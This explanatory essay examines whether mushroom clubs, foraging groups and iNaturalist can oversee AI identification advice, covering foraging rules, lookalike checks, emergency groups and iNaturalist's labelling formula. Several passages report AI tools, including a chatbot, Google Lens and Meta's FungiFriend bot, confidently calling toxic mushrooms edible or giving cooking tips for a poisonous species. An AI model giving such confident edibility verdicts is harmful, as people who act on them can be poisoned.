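# Amateur verification communities as a check on AI advice

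## What are these communities, and what would it mean for them to oversee AI advice?

Amateur verification communities are groups of hobbyists who check one another's identifications of wild plants, animals and fungi. The process is similar in mushroom clubs, in online groups and on the website iNaturalist. Someone presents a find with whatever evidence they have, others give their opinions, and the group trusts a name once several people agree on it. Many people now ask an AI system to identify their finds instead, and it answers within seconds but is sometimes wrong. Because these communities have long experience catching wrong names, they seem like a natural check on AI answers.

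Suppose a walker finds a pale mushroom in a wood, photographs it and asks, "Can I eat this?" The photo shows a white cap and the upper part of the stem, but fallen leaves hide the base, and missing what is there could be fatal. In *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for China's state broadcaster, 张 and 胡 (2026) quote a specialist on how a deadly pale *Amanita* differs from an edible lookalike, the white termite mushroom. The *Amanita* has a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and its long, root-like base extends down to an insect nest. Young specimens can be even harder to identify. Derstine (2020), a physician who went collecting with mycologists, learned that nobody can tell young edible puffballs from young death caps without cutting them in half.

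People in the walker's position have acted on AI answers. 张 and 胡 report that in July 2026 a resident of Guizhou province in China checked a wild mushroom with an AI tool, got the result "non-toxic" and cooked it, and all three members of the family fell ill. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists who track poisonings warned that autumn of a jump in mushroom cases and suspected AI identification was a cause. This is only a suspicion, since a heavy mushroom season would also raise the count.

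### The name and the meal

The walker has asked both what species the mushroom is and whether this specimen is safe for this person to eat. The North American Mycological Association's *Wild Mushroom Safety* says the standard of certainty has to rise when the question changes from "What mushroom is this?" to "Can I eat this?"

A correctly identified mushroom or plant can still cause harm. Morels are prized as food, but the association links raw or undercooked ones to serious poisoning and even death. Some people react badly to food that others eat without trouble, as a member of iNaturalist's forum noted in *Feedback on a learning app for edible wild plants*. Expert opinion also changes. Cascade Mycological Society's *Who are you and can I eat you* warns that the edibility status of various mushrooms has changed over time.

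An identification may also apply to a different mushroom from the one being eaten. A writer for the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) took spore prints, the patterns that falling spores leave on a surface, from three mushrooms on a lawn and concluded that they were shaggy parasols, but still would not eat them. Nobody had tested a second patch about 50 feet away. A mushroom old enough to drop spores is also too old to eat, so the print always has to come from a different mushroom than the one eaten.

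Conversely, someone who mistakes one edible species for another may come to no harm. The number of wrong names therefore doesn't show how many answers were dangerous.

iNaturalist answers only the species question. It collects observations, each a record of one organism at one place and time, and computes a label for them from the identifications that people add. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* describes this label, the Community Taxon, as what the community thinks the observation depicts. (A taxon is a named group of organisms at any level, such as a species, genus or family.) Even Research Grade, the site's status for well-supported records, concerns the name and the record and has nothing to do with dinner. iNaturalist's *Terms of Use* (2023) disclaim responsibility for harm from mislabelled observations. Other naturalists draw the same line: MykoWeb's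 *Fungi of California* tells readers that it is not meant as a guide to edible mushrooms and sends them to experienced collectors. If iNaturalist's members name the walker's mushroom correctly, the walker still has to take the other question elsewhere.

### Societies, online groups and iNaturalist

Mycological societies are the oldest of these communities and the best placed to examine a specimen. The Los Angeles Mycological Society's *Identifying Mushrooms* lists several forays (group collecting trips with experts) a season for beginners, and a contact point for people who want a find identified. At a foray, an identifier (a person who names what others have found) can dig out the base of the walker's mushroom and cut it open. The North American Mycological Association also runs a network of volunteers who identify mushrooms for doctors and vets in emergencies, so amateurs already do serious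 safety work, though in those cases the mushroom has already been eaten.

Online identification groups reach more people than in-person ones, but their members can't examine the specimen itself. The asker, the person who brings the find, posts photographs and a description, and strangers reply. *Does anyone read these?* reproduces advice written for an Australian mushroom group on Facebook, whose members try to answer every request. The more information the asker supplies, the better the chance of a correct answer. Smell and staining reactions help, but photographs don't convey them, so members depend on the asker to report them.

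iNaturalist, a nonprofit website and app, is the largest and the best measured. A user uploads photographs, and image-recognition software suggests names. The user accepts one or enters something broader, such as "Fungi", and other members then agree or propose another name. iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists* gives the current size as more than 300 million observations and over 550,000 species. By January 2026, according to iNaturalist (2026), more than 4 million accounts had added at least one observation that others could verify. The identifiers are a much smaller group: some 430,000 in mid-2025, according to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*.

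Totals like these are a poor guide to who is available to look at a pale mushroom in a particular wood. *Network Analysis of the iNaturalist Citizen Science Community* (Liu and Jiralerspong, 2023) mapped who had identified what in one region of the Canadian Rockies, using about 41,000 Research Grade observations, 2,998 identifiers and 1,816 species. Hundreds of people had identified bighorn sheep, but a single specialist had identified a cluster of mushroom species. The study covers only one region, and its data credited one identifier per observation, so other members may have agreed with that specialist. Many people could also name the more distinctive mushrooms. Still, the map suggests that a community with hundreds of thousands of identifiers may depend on one person for the finds that matter most here.

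### Apps and chatbots

"AI advice" covers two different kinds of product. One is the image-recognition app, which takes a photograph and returns names from a fixed list. The list behind iNaturalist's suggestions held 112,613 taxa in January 2026, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), and a taxon is added after members have supplied around 100 photographs and 60 observations. If the species of the walker's mushroom isn't on the list, the app cannot return the right species name, however good the picture.

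A chatbot is a general AI system that answers in free text, often from a photograph as well as words. It will directly answer the walker's question about whether something can be eaten. *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒* (董, 2026), a newspaper commentary, discusses reports that the Chinese chatbot Doubao misjudged a mushroom and that a user was poisoned as a result. An executive of Douyin Group responded that AI answers are for reference only where personal safety is at stake. That is a strange caveat for an answer to "Can I eat this?", because the asker has little use for the answer except to decide whether to eat.

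The specialists whom 张 and 胡 interviewed say that photo identification software finds the labelled pictures that look most similar, then looks up whether the species they show is poisonous. A chatbot doesn't necessarily work in these two steps. In either case, a mistake about the species can make the safety verdict wrong, and an asker who sees only "non-toxic" cannot tell that this has happened.

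For anyone hoping to check the answers, the larger difference is that an accepted suggestion on iNaturalist appears publicly beside the photograph, where any member can contradict it, while a chatbot's reply goes to one person in private. The products are becoming less distinct, however. cyanheads' *inaturalist-mcp-server*, a tool from an outside developer, lets chatbots search iNaturalist for lookalikes and read its identification threads. A chatbot could then relay what members had written about other mushrooms, although no member had seen the walker's mushroom.

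iNaturalist has itself approached that line and drawn back. In June 2025 it accepted $1.5 million from Google's philanthropic arm to develop generative AI that would explain its suggestions. Members protested, some of them because they feared misinformation about species. A post in the forum thread *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* sets out the revised plan for 2026, a search system over identifiers' existing remarks that neither summarizes nor alters them.

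### What oversight requires

People oversee AI answers when they check them, can detect errors, and can stop or correct the consequences. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. In their account, whether overseers catch errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

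The checker needs access to the evidence. Someone who reads only the chatbot's reply can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and a wrong reply may sound as plausible as a right one. For a mushroom, the evidence is at least the photograph, and preferably also the base of the stem and the cut flesh.

The checker also needs to be able to detect the error, which requires knowing the local lookalikes and recognizing when a picture isn't enough to tell them apart. If the AI confidently gave a name, replying "Nobody can tell from this" counts as detecting an error.

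Finally, somebody must have the power to change what happens next. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer must be able to affect the system or its effects, not just observe. European law similarly calls for overseers of high-risk AI systems who can disregard, override or reverse an output, or halt the system (European Commission, *Article 14*).

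In the mushroom case, the walker has the specimen and decides whether to eat it, the identifier has the knowledge, and only the company that runs the chatbot can change it. Any scheme for community oversight has to bring at least two of these three together.

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not arise incidentally, but needs people with assigned roles and training. Nobody has assigned hobbyists to watch over chatbots. This requirement seems too strict for a single mushroom, because what matters is whether a warning arrives before the meal. But it is a reasonable objection to relying on such communities in general, because a check that nobody has undertaken to perform can lapse without anyone noticing.

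### Three ways a community could do it

The most direct way for a community to oversee AI advice is for the asker to bring it the AI's answer before acting on it. The walker posts the photograph, or better, takes the mushroom to a society, and waits. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, since it can stop a single output before it does harm. It can meet all three requirements, because the asker can go back for more evidence and can throw the mushroom away. But it depends on the asker having doubts, and the Guizhou family cooked the mushroom once they had an answer.

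Members can also correct AI suggestions inside their own platform. If the walker uploads the photograph to iNaturalist and accepts a wrong suggestion, another member can add a different identification, and if enough members agree, the label changes. iNaturalist updates its image model every month or two, partly to include corrected misidentifications, so members also have some influence over later suggestions. Gaube and colleagues call changing the system in this way "systemic oversight". But members usually have only the photographs to go on, and their corrections give them no control over another company's chatbot. A correction can also come too late, after the walker has eaten what they photographed.

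A community could instead test a sample of AI answers and publish the error rate. Members would gather photographs of mushrooms they had identified from the specimens, give them to a chatbot with the walker's question, and score the replies. One precedent is iNaturalist's Observation Accuracy Experiment, which tests the site's own data and ran another round in 2025.

Sampling is attractive because the work does not grow with the number of answers. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of about three percentage points either way, whether the chatbot gives a hundred thousand such answers or a hundred million. Measuring rare errors takes far larger samples. Finding no deadly mistakes in 300 answers is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one in a hundred, which would be terrible. A published error rate protects people only if askers,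 companies or regulators act on it.

### Volume and participation

One doubt is whether these communities have enough people to check AI advice on top of the observations their own members submit. The City Nature Challenge is an annual event in which people in cities around the world record as much wildlife as they can over a few days. City Nature Challenge's *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026) lists 3,001,825 observations by 106,354 people, and 27,642 people who made identifications. That is about 109 observations for every identifier, and 40% of the observations had reached Research Grade in those results.

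The other doubt is whether enough people will keep taking part. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that overseers must remain willing and attentive, but volunteers can stop whenever they like. iNaturalist's *3,000,000 Observers!* reports that of roughly 4.5 million people who visited the site or used its apps in March 2024, only about 245,000 posted an observation. One member complained in the forum thread *Blog Post Discussion* that the site actively recruits observers but not identifiers. Chatbots could make the shortage worse, because a walker who gets a quick answer in private has less reason to join a foray or post a photograph, and so is less likely to learn to identify mushrooms for others.

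## What do foragers require before eating a find?

Mycological societies give foragers much the same rules. *The Mycophagist's Ten Commandments*, by Fischer and Bessette, begins with "Never eat a mushroom unless it is positively identified as edible", and at least one mushroom group has adopted the whole list as its safety advice. A matching picture is not enough for positive identification. The University of Kentucky tells collectors to know every poisonous lookalike as well, so a forager needs reasons to rule out those species in addition to reasons for thinking the mushroom is an edible one.

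### Written rules and customs

The written rules put most of the burden on the eater. Wisconsin Mycological Society's *Avoiding Mistakes* tells foragers, "Don't blindly take someone else's word on identification or edibility." Western Pennsylvania Mushroom Club's *Newsletter* (2023) tells members on walks not to accept an identification from the person standing next to them, who may know less than they do. Only the club's mycologists and identifiers should give advice, and members should still check the books themselves at home. Neither club says how many opinions would be enough. Both expect the eater to learn to identify the mushroom, so another person's answer (or a chatbot's) is at most a place to start.

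The North American Mycological Association warns that "a single photograph is never enough", and the Mycological Society of Toronto's *Mushroom Identification* calls any identification from a photo tentative. It strongly recommends eating no wild mushroom without an experienced mycologist's guidance in person. The Toronto society's caution is partly about lawsuits, since it cites liability as its reason for not giving firm identifications.

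Another written rule, from the Cascade Mycological Society, asks collectors to "identify each and every mushroom" they pick. In Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk*, Rick Claypool, who works for the consumer group, describes learning why. He had gathered honey mushrooms from a wood full of them, after identifying the species with books, websites and an iNaturalist app. After eating some, he felt ill and read that the deadly galerina, a little brown mushroom, can grow in the same place at the same time. He called an ambulance. He was having a panic attack, perhaps partly brought on by undercooked honey mushrooms, but his fear was reasonable because identifying the species in the wood did not rule out a galerina among the mushrooms he ate.

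For uncertain finds, the Cascade society and the Alabama Mushroom Society both print the line "When in doubt, throw it out." This rule makes the others workable because the forager doesn't have to resolve every doubt. If two experienced people disagree, nobody answers, or the base of the stem is missing, the forager discards the mushroom.

The societies also have rules for the meal. Wisconsin's members should eat only a little of a new species and keep a few specimens in the refrigerator so that a poison centre can identify them if someone falls ill. OHSU (2024), a medical university in Oregon, advises trying only one new type of foraged mushroom at a time. Eating a small portion is a sensible way to test for personal intolerance, but a poor way to check the identification, because a small amount of death cap can kill and the toxin in some webcaps may cause no symptoms for one or two weeks.

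Foragers also pass on customs that don't depend on a society adopting them. A forager writing on iNaturalist's Canadian site, in *Safe ethical foraging*, won't eat anything they can't identify personally, and posts photographs only to get "other eyes" on a find they have already named. In *Edible fungi some basic guidelines*, a forum member with over 20 years of collecting accepts nothing below "100% certainty". Cleveland Clinic's *Poisonous Mushrooms* repeats the best-known saying, that there are old mushroom hunters and bold mushroom hunters but no old, bold ones.

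Washington Poison Center's *A Mushroom PSA from our Fun-Guys and Gals* begins its advice on foraged mushrooms with "Don't eat them" and makes an exception only for experts. That is probably the better rule for someone who will never learn the lookalikes.

### What a physical check adds

Suppose the walker goes back and digs up the whole pale mushroom to look for the cup that would point to a death cap or another deadly *Amanita*. Snapping the stem may leave the cup in the soil. The Wisconsin Mycological Society tells members to beware of any mushroom with a ring on its stalk, a cup or an enlarged base. Members who follow that advice will miss some good edible mushrooms, such as Caesar's amanita, which shares several features with the death cap. According to Public Citizen, Rhode Island considers the whole genus too risky for commercial sale.

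Other lookalikes can be told apart by the underside of the cap. The Alabama Mushroom Society shows a young, poisonous jack-o'-lantern that could pass for a chanterelle from above. Underneath, the jack-o'-lantern has thin, sharp-edged gills, while a chanterelle has blunt ridges. Gills also help distinguish the edible deer mushroom from the deadly galerina, which both grow on wood. The deer mushroom's gills stop short of the stem, while the galerina's join it. A galerina usually has a faint ring too, but it can fade with age.

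Webcaps also lose an important feature as they mature, the cobweb-like veil over the gills that distinguishes young ones from edible blewits. This is a good reason to follow the Western Pennsylvania club's advice to dig up three specimens of the same species at different stages of development.

A spore print can help tell a blewit from a webcap when the veil has gone, though it takes some hours. The blewit's print is pale and pinkish, while the webcap's is rusty brown. The same test separates honey mushrooms, which print white or cream, from galerina, which prints rusty brown.

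Checking spore color would also have prevented a poisoning that Jack Gilbert, a moderator of a Facebook mushroom group, described in 2022. Public Citizen reprints his account. A friend of Gilbert's pointed Google Lens, an image-search app, at a patch of mushrooms. The app returned *Macrolepiota procera*, the parasol, with the rating "Choice edible". The friend and their spouse ate a panful and were ill for hours. The mushrooms were *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, which foragers call "the vomiter" and which has green spores instead of the parasol's white ones.

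Foragers have to cut a puffball open to rule out a young *Amanita*, and Wisconsin's rule is to eat only those that are pure white and uniform inside. Cutting a mushroom can also reveal maggots or a change of colour. The yellow-stainer, a poisonous relative of the field mushroom, turns bright yellow at the base of the stem when cut and smells of ink or disinfectant.

Habitat is weaker evidence, though it sometimes settles an identification. Chanterelles grow from soil and jack-o'-lanterns from wood, but the wood may be a buried root, so a jack-o'-lantern can seem to grow from soil. Habitat doesn't help distinguish honey mushrooms from galerinas, since both can grow on the same log. Region matters too. The Mycological Society of Toronto won't identify finds from outside Ontario because its members know only their own area's species. A doctor quoted by Cleveland Clinic warns that travellers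 fall ill from mushrooms that look exactly like a safe one back home.

Even a local forager's list of lookalikes can go out of date. The University of Virginia (2025) announced that an author of its mushroom guide had found *Cortinarius orellanosus*, a highly poisonous webcap, at two places in Virginia. Nobody had recorded the species in the state before, so a careful forager there would have had no reason to check for it.

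Some finds can't be identified with any of these checks. Galloway Wild Foods' *Help Identifying Fungi and Plants as potential Wild Food* describes its author's foray with a professional mycologist, on which at least a third of the species couldn't be definitely named without a microscope. A forager without one should throw such a mushroom away.

### How groups enforce the rules

Clubs can control who names a find much more easily than who eats it. At the end of a Western Pennsylvania Mushroom Club walk, the mushrooms go onto paper plates, and the club's mycologist or identifier labels only those they know well, so a missing label is also useful information. The club ended 2022 with more than 1,000 members, and in early 2023 it listed six mycologists, one bolete specialist and about 20 identifiers. Members sign an agreement that deciding whether a mushroom may be eaten is their "sole responsibility".

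Approved identifiers also make mistakes. After the club's 2022 foray, volunteers obtained DNA sequences from 570 mushrooms, and the member who reviewed them wrote that several results "embarrassed the 'experts'" who had helped name the specimens. Some of the sequences were mix-ups, and the review gives no error rate, so it shows only that experienced people can be wrong even with the specimen in hand.

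Some countries have official inspectors. Italy has public Mycological Inspectorates across much of its territory, but La Rosa, Corrias and Pintor, in *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia*, found that many people don't know the service exists. British foragers sometimes envy continental Europe's pharmacists. The forum member who insists on "100% certainty" says these pharmacists are trained to identify fungi and calls them an "excellent system", though a forum post is weak evidence of how well the system works.

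Online moderators can delete a guess or close a thread, but someone may already have read the guess. Many fungi forums therefore ban talk of edibility, according to Galloway Wild Foods. Its author adds that misidentifications by knowledgeable, well-meaning experts online have led to poisonings and deaths. He will say what he thinks a mushroom is, but leaves the asker to decide whether to agree and whether to eat it. At least a third of the people who write to him ask only whether a find is edible. The Wisconsin Mycological Society does not identify finds through its website at all and instead sends people to iNaturalist and similar sites. A ban on edibility talk prevents the most dangerous replies, but an asker who gets a species name can still look up a recipe.

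### The emergency group

A Facebook group for people who have already eaten something has the strictest online rules. Kerry Woodfield, a foraging instructor in England, co-founded Poisons Help; Emergency Identification for Mushrooms & Plants after years of seeing worried parents and dog owners post in whatever group they could find. In Science Friday's *How A Facebook Group Helps People Identify Mysterious Mushrooms* (2022), Woodfield describes the case that prompted it, in which a five-year-old who could not speak had eaten part of a webcap, from a genus of more than 600 species. Volunteers were afraid to go to sleep or drive to work in case nobody else was watching. They kept tagging one another in until somebody could name the mushroom, which turned out to be harmless.

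By 2022 the group had over 130,000 members and more than 200 volunteer botanists and mycologists, spread around the world so that someone would be awake at any hour. *A Good Emergency Resource* (Griswold, 2022) describes its rules. The asker must give the location without abbreviations ("Georgia" once caused confusion), say whether the patient is a dog, a cat or a human, report the time since the meal, and post clear photographs with something to show scale. Only administrators may comment until the case closes. The group chooses administrators for their record of sound identifications, and many are self-taught.

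Woodfield says that at least three of them must agree, so that if one has a bad day, the others can explain why the name is wrong. She also values people who say when they don't recognize something. But a writer on a doctors' forum notes, in *Great plant fungi resource facebook based*, that Facebook's own limits make it hard to hold back every unvetted comment. The same writer had seen the group answer a hospital's case in under 15 minutes, while a call from an expert found through other channels took "way too long".

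In one early case, the group departed from its usual practice. A hospital in Pakistan wrote that three boys had eaten a red berry, two had died and the third was unconscious. Nobody in the group knew the local plants, so Woodfield searched the web, matched the berry to pictures and sent the hospital a name. The third boy lived. A forager can throw a find away, and should not eat it on the basis of a single identification from web pictures. The hospital had to treat a boy who had already eaten the berry.

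In an emergency, too, wrongly calling a mushroom harmless is worse than wrongly calling it poisonous. The first mistake may keep a poisoned child at home, while the second may send a family to hospital unnecessarily. Calling a mushroom harmless should therefore require a standard of evidence close to the one for eating it.

Public services have built similar arrangements with paid staff. Norway's poison centre employs certified mushroom experts and contracts a mycologist to reply within 10 minutes, using phone photographs and a description of the habitat, according to *A retrospective evaluation of mushroom ingestions in 421 dogs in Norway*. *A network system for the prevention and treatment of mushroom poisoning* describes how mycologists in Yunnan, in southwest China, give a preliminary name from pictures sent over WeChat, which a national institute then confirms with molecular tests. Woodfield's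 volunteers have no contract. Woodfield herself has pulled over at the roadside to answer one case and handed over the baby she was feeding to answer another.

### A bot in the foraging group

In 2024 Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to the Northeast Mushroom Identification & Discussion Facebook group, where Gilbert was a moderator and beginners often ask about their finds. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reports that a member asked the bot how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a mushroom once thought edible that accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death. The bot called it "edible but rare" and listed pickling, soups, stews and sautéing in butter as ways to prepare it.

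The member had supplied the species name, so three identifiers agreeing on it would have done nothing to prevent the error.

A moderator told 404 Media that Meta had added the bot automatically and that "we are most certainly removing it from here". So the group had some control over the AI in its own space, but only after the bot had started answering. On phones, Facebook showed the bot as the first option in the group. Other members could not correct what it told someone in private. Claypool expected it to attract beginners who were afraid of asking a stupid question, and beginners are the least able to spot a bad answer.

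### How many opinions are enough?

A simplified calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than survey data, shows why a second or third opinion is worth having. Suppose one find in ten is a toxic lookalike, each identifier misses a toxic lookalike 5% of the time, and identifiers always name edible finds correctly.

Take 1,000 finds, of which 100 are toxic and 900 edible. One identifier passes all 900 edible finds and, by mistake, 5 of the toxic ones. Of the 905 finds with an "edible" verdict, 5 are toxic, or 1 in 181. A second identifier, judging independently, would miss 5% of those 5. After *n* "edible" verdicts the remaining risk is

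0.1 × 0.05ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.9),

which works out at 1 in (9 × 20ⁿ + 1). Each further verdict cuts the risk about twentyfold. If identifiers miss 20% of toxic lookalikes, each verdict cuts it only about fivefold.

| Independent "edible" verdicts | Remaining risk, 5% missed | Remaining risk, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 180 | about 1 in 46 |
| 2 | about 1 in 3,600 | about 1 in 230 |
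| 3 | about 1 in 72,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 4 | about 1 in 1.4 million | about 1 in 5,600 |

The acceptable risk per meal depends on how much harm the lookalike does and how often the person eats wild mushrooms. Someone who has 20 such meals a year for 30 years eats 600. At a risk of 1 in 3,600 per meal, that person has about a 15% chance of eating a toxic lookalike at some point. At 1 in 72,000 the chance is about 1 in 120, and at 1 in 1.4 million it is about 1 in 2,400.

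Some people might reasonably settle for two opinions if the lookalike causes a night of vomiting, but if it destroys the liver, even a 1 in 120 risk over a lifetime is a lot to accept. The benefit is one meal, which the walker could replace with mushrooms from a shop, so a risk of death much above one in a million is hard to justify. In this example, it takes a fourth verdict to bring the risk that low.

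A forager can also start from a lower risk. Someone who collects only distinctive species and digs up every stem may have one toxic lookalike in a hundred finds. With a 5% miss rate per verdict, three verdicts leave a risk of about 1 in 790,000. The physical check partly substitutes for another opinion.

Real identifiers reject some edible finds too. If each wrongly rejects one edible mushroom in ten, a forager who requires four of them to agree will throw away 34% of the edible ones. The risk that a mushroom all four pass is poisonous rises slightly, to about 1 in 940,000. Losing that much food seems reasonable when the poison can kill.

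All of these figures depend on the verdicts being independent. Four people may all make the same mistake if they look at the same photograph and it doesn't show the stem base, or if they see one another's answers.

### Do the rules prevent poisoning?

There is good reason to think the rules help. Gilbert's friend broke several of them, and following any one, such as waiting for a second person or examining the spores, would probably have kept the mushrooms from being cooked. Griswold quotes a finding that misidentification of edible species appears to be the most common cause of mushroom poisoning in the United States, and education might prevent it. But nobody seems to have shown that foragers who follow the rules are poisoned less often than those who don't.

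National poisoning totals can't settle this, because they don't measure how many people forage, how many foraged meals they eat or what checks they make. American poison centres recorded about 7,400 mushroom cases a year over the first two decades of this century, according to Public Citizen. Roughly 39 a year caused major harm and about three were fatal. The totals also include people who weren't foraging. Woodfield says most of her group's cases are toddlers and puppies, and a rule about second opinions wouldn't protect them.

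In most studies, doctors identify the exact mushroom species in only 5–27% of poisoning cases, according to *Mushroom Poisoning*, a study of a Swiss emergency department over 17 years. The Swiss hospital identified the species in almost half of its cases, which its researchers attributed to close contact with mycologists and the national poison service.

Experts are clearly useful after someone has eaten a mushroom. *Mushroom for Improvement Case Report* (Bhagat, Tweet and Aks, 2022) describes a patient whose mushroom a local mycologist recognized as non-toxic. The doctors looked for another cause and found an inflamed gallbladder. The Western Pennsylvania Mushroom Club's *Emergency Mushroom Identification through Social Media* explains how doctors at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh worked with club members to compare emergency identifications on social media with verified expert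 opinion. That is a proper way to test a group's accuracy, but identifying a mushroom accurately after a poisoning is different from preventing one.

Experienced foragers tend to offer their own survival as evidence of their skill. One forum member with 20 years of collecting says, "I'm still alive, so I reckon I know a bit about it." That may be true, but foragers who died of a mistake can't post, and one who skipped checks and got lucky could write the same sentence.

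Better evidence would come from asking poisoned and unpoisoned foragers the same questions: who named the mushroom, whether anybody examined the whole specimen, and whether the eater had doubts. The North American Mycological Association's register of poisonings is the obvious place to collect the poisoned foragers' answers, but it historically received reports of only about 1% of cases. Beug (2021) writes that reporting has since dropped significantly, partly because of privacy laws and because many people dealing with a poisoning now go straight to a Facebook group.

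## How does iNaturalist turn several opinions into one label?

iNaturalist combines people's opinions with a formula, and it uses the same formula for a deadly mushroom as for a sparrow. A forager seeking agreement without the site has to find several people to ask and decide what to do if one of them objects.

Suppose the walker photographs the pale mushroom from several sides and uploads the pictures. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* (2025), an observation is "verifiable" if it has a date, a location and photographs or sounds, and if the organism isn't captive or cultivated. Its status is then "Needs ID". The walker knows only that it is a fungus, so enters "Fungi".

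An iNaturalist observation can have two labels, the Observation Taxon and the Community Taxon. The Observation Taxon is the name at the top of the page, and iNaturalist uses it when sharing records with outside databases. It needs only one identification, while the Community Taxon needs at least two.

While nobody disagrees, the Observation Taxon moves to the most specific name that anyone has proposed. If one identifier adds "death cap" to the walker's "Fungi", the heading changes to death cap, although the Community Taxon is still Fungi. The heading would change just as easily if the walker accepted a wrong suggestion from the image-recognition software. iNaturalist's staff were divided over this arrangement when it was introduced. One saw no reason to hold back a name that nobody had contradicted, but the developer who announced the change expected it to help careless identifiers move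 observations to the wrong taxon. The developer's worry matters more to anyone thinking of eating the find, because the name in the heading may be one person's guess.

### The formula

iNaturalist gives a score to every taxon that somebody has named on the observation, and to every larger group that contains it:

score = cumulative count ÷ (cumulative count + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

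- The cumulative count is the number of identifications of that taxon or of anything within it. An identification of death cap counts towards the death cap, the genus *Amanita* and Fungi.
- Disagreements are identifications of something on a different branch of the tree of life. An identification of a grisette, another kind of *Amanita*, is a disagreement with death cap but not with *Amanita*.
- Ancestor disagreements are identifications of a larger group by people who also state that they reject the more specific name.

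The Community Taxon is the most specific taxon with at least two identifications and a score above 2/3. A broad identification that rejects nothing, such as the walker's "Fungi", doesn't lower the death cap's score.

Here is how the label would change as four more people add their opinions.

| Identification added | Score for death cap | Score for *Amanita* | Community Taxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi (the walker) | none | none | none |
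| Death cap | 1/1, but only one identification | 1/1, but only one identification | Fungi |
| Death cap | 2/2 | 2/2 | Death cap |
| Grisette | 2/3 | 3/3 | *Amanita* |
| Death cap | 3/4 | 4/4 | Death cap |

The grisette identification lowers the death cap's score to exactly 2/3. A species needs a score above 2/3, so the label moves back to the genus. One more identification of death cap restores the species. Splits of two against one are common. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a member points to a project that has gathered over half a million observations stuck in this kind of disagreement.

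In general, if *d* people have named other species, more than 2*d* people have to name the right one. This makes a wrong label much easier to remove than to replace. If four people agree on a wrong species, two people who disagree are enough to remove the species label (4/6 is exactly 2/3), but it takes nine correct identifications to put the right name there. This matches what identifiers describe. In *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?*, one recalls having to call in eight to ten others to correct observations on which four or five people had agreed on the wrong name and then stopped using the site.

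iNaturalist says that the formula "slightly favors dissent" on purpose, because dissenters are often correct. Foragers favour dissent far more strongly. If three people call the walker's mushroom a white termite mushroom and one calls it a death cap, the score for termite mushroom is 3/4, and iNaturalist's label is the name of an edible species. A forager who follows the clubs' rules would throw the mushroom away. With two votes against one, the label would retreat to Agaricales, the order to which both mushrooms belong, and nothing in that name would warn the walker that somebody had seen a death cap. The individual identifications stay on the page, and anyone with a safety question should read those and not just the label.

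### Rejecting a name without having a better one

Identifiers often know that a name is wrong without knowing the right one. They can then enter a broader group they are sure of. At first, iNaturalist counted any broader identification as a disagreement if it followed a more specific one. This confused people who had only meant to give the most specific identification they could. iNaturalist's *Identification Disagreements Are Now Explicit* announced the present system, in which the site prompts identifiers to say whether they mean to disagree.

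The disagreement can then count against the correct species. Suppose the walker accepts a suggestion of white termite mushroom. An identifier sees that this is wrong but can't name the mushroom, so they enter "Agaricales" and choose to disagree. Later, three specialists identify a death cap. iNaturalist counts the objection against everything below Agaricales, including the death cap, which the objector had never considered. The death cap's score is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1), or 3/5, and the label stays at Agaricales. A fourth specialist brings the score to exactly 2/3, which is still too low, and a fifth changes the label to death cap. Without the objection, three specialists would have been enough. Each such objection adds two to the number of identifications the correct species needs.

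iNaturalist's *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements*, a staff post from 2019, calls this a "branch disagreement". The alternative, a "leading disagreement", would reject only the name currently on the observation. The post concedes that this is what most people mean, and it sets out a plan to let identifiers choose between the two. In later comments staff wrote that they had no plans to change how disagreements work. They did make one repair, around 2024. If the person who proposed the disputed name withdraws it, the objection no longer counts against other names. In the example, two specialists would then be enough, but only if the walker comes back to withdraw the termite mushroom.

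Identifiers have objected to the rule for years. One commenter on the post describes a plant labelled as a broad bean. The commenter can see that the label is wrong, but knows only that the plant is a dicot, part of a very large group of flowering plants, and doesn't want to rule out every other dicot. Another complains that the site's wording mentions only the disputed species while its code rejects much more, and says that identifiers are "being lied to". In *Blog Post Discussion*, a member argues in 2026 that the rule does the most damage when experts correct bad computer vision suggestions. An expert on one genus can see that the software has wrongly placed that genus in a distant region, but doesn't know the region's other species, so enters something very broad. The correction then blocks people who do know those species.

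The rule has some merit. Staff wanted to stop a label from becoming more specific than the evidence allows. If photographs of a mushroom don't show the base of the stem, "Agaricales, and nobody can say more from this" may be the best answer available. One commenter thought that poor evidence should be handled by a separate vote on quality. Another replied with the example of a frog that people can identify only by its belly, photographed from above. Knowing that the picture is not enough is part of identifying the frog, and the same is true of a mushroom with a buried cup. This justifies offering branch disagreement as an option, as the 2019 plan would have done, but not applying it to people who meant something else.

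### From label to Research Grade

To become Research Grade, an observation must remain verifiable, and its Community Taxon must normally be a species or something more specific. Members can vote that the date or place looks wrong, that the organism isn't wild, or that there is no recent evidence of an organism at all. An observation also fails if its photographs show several unrelated organisms, or if somebody has used AI to add, remove or replace part of the picture. Observations that fail these conditions become "Casual". No condition requires the photographs to show the features that separate the species from its lookalikes. Identifiers judge that themselves, and they can vote to return an observation to Needs ID if they think it needs more opinions.

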